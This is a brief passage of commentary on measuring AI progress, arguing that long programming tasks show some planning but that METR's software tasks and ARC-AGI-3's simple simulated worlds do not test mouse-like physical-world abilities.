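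The recent results weaken the part about planning, since a system that completes a 16-hour programming task has to plan in some sense. The part about the physical world holds up better, because METR's tasks are mostly software work and the worlds in ARC-AGI-3 are simple and simulated. Neither tests whether a machine could find food in an unfamiliar field, avoid a predator and remember the way home, as a mouse does. AI systems acquired many human abilities without first acquiring a mouse's, so we can't measure their progress on a scale from mouse to human.
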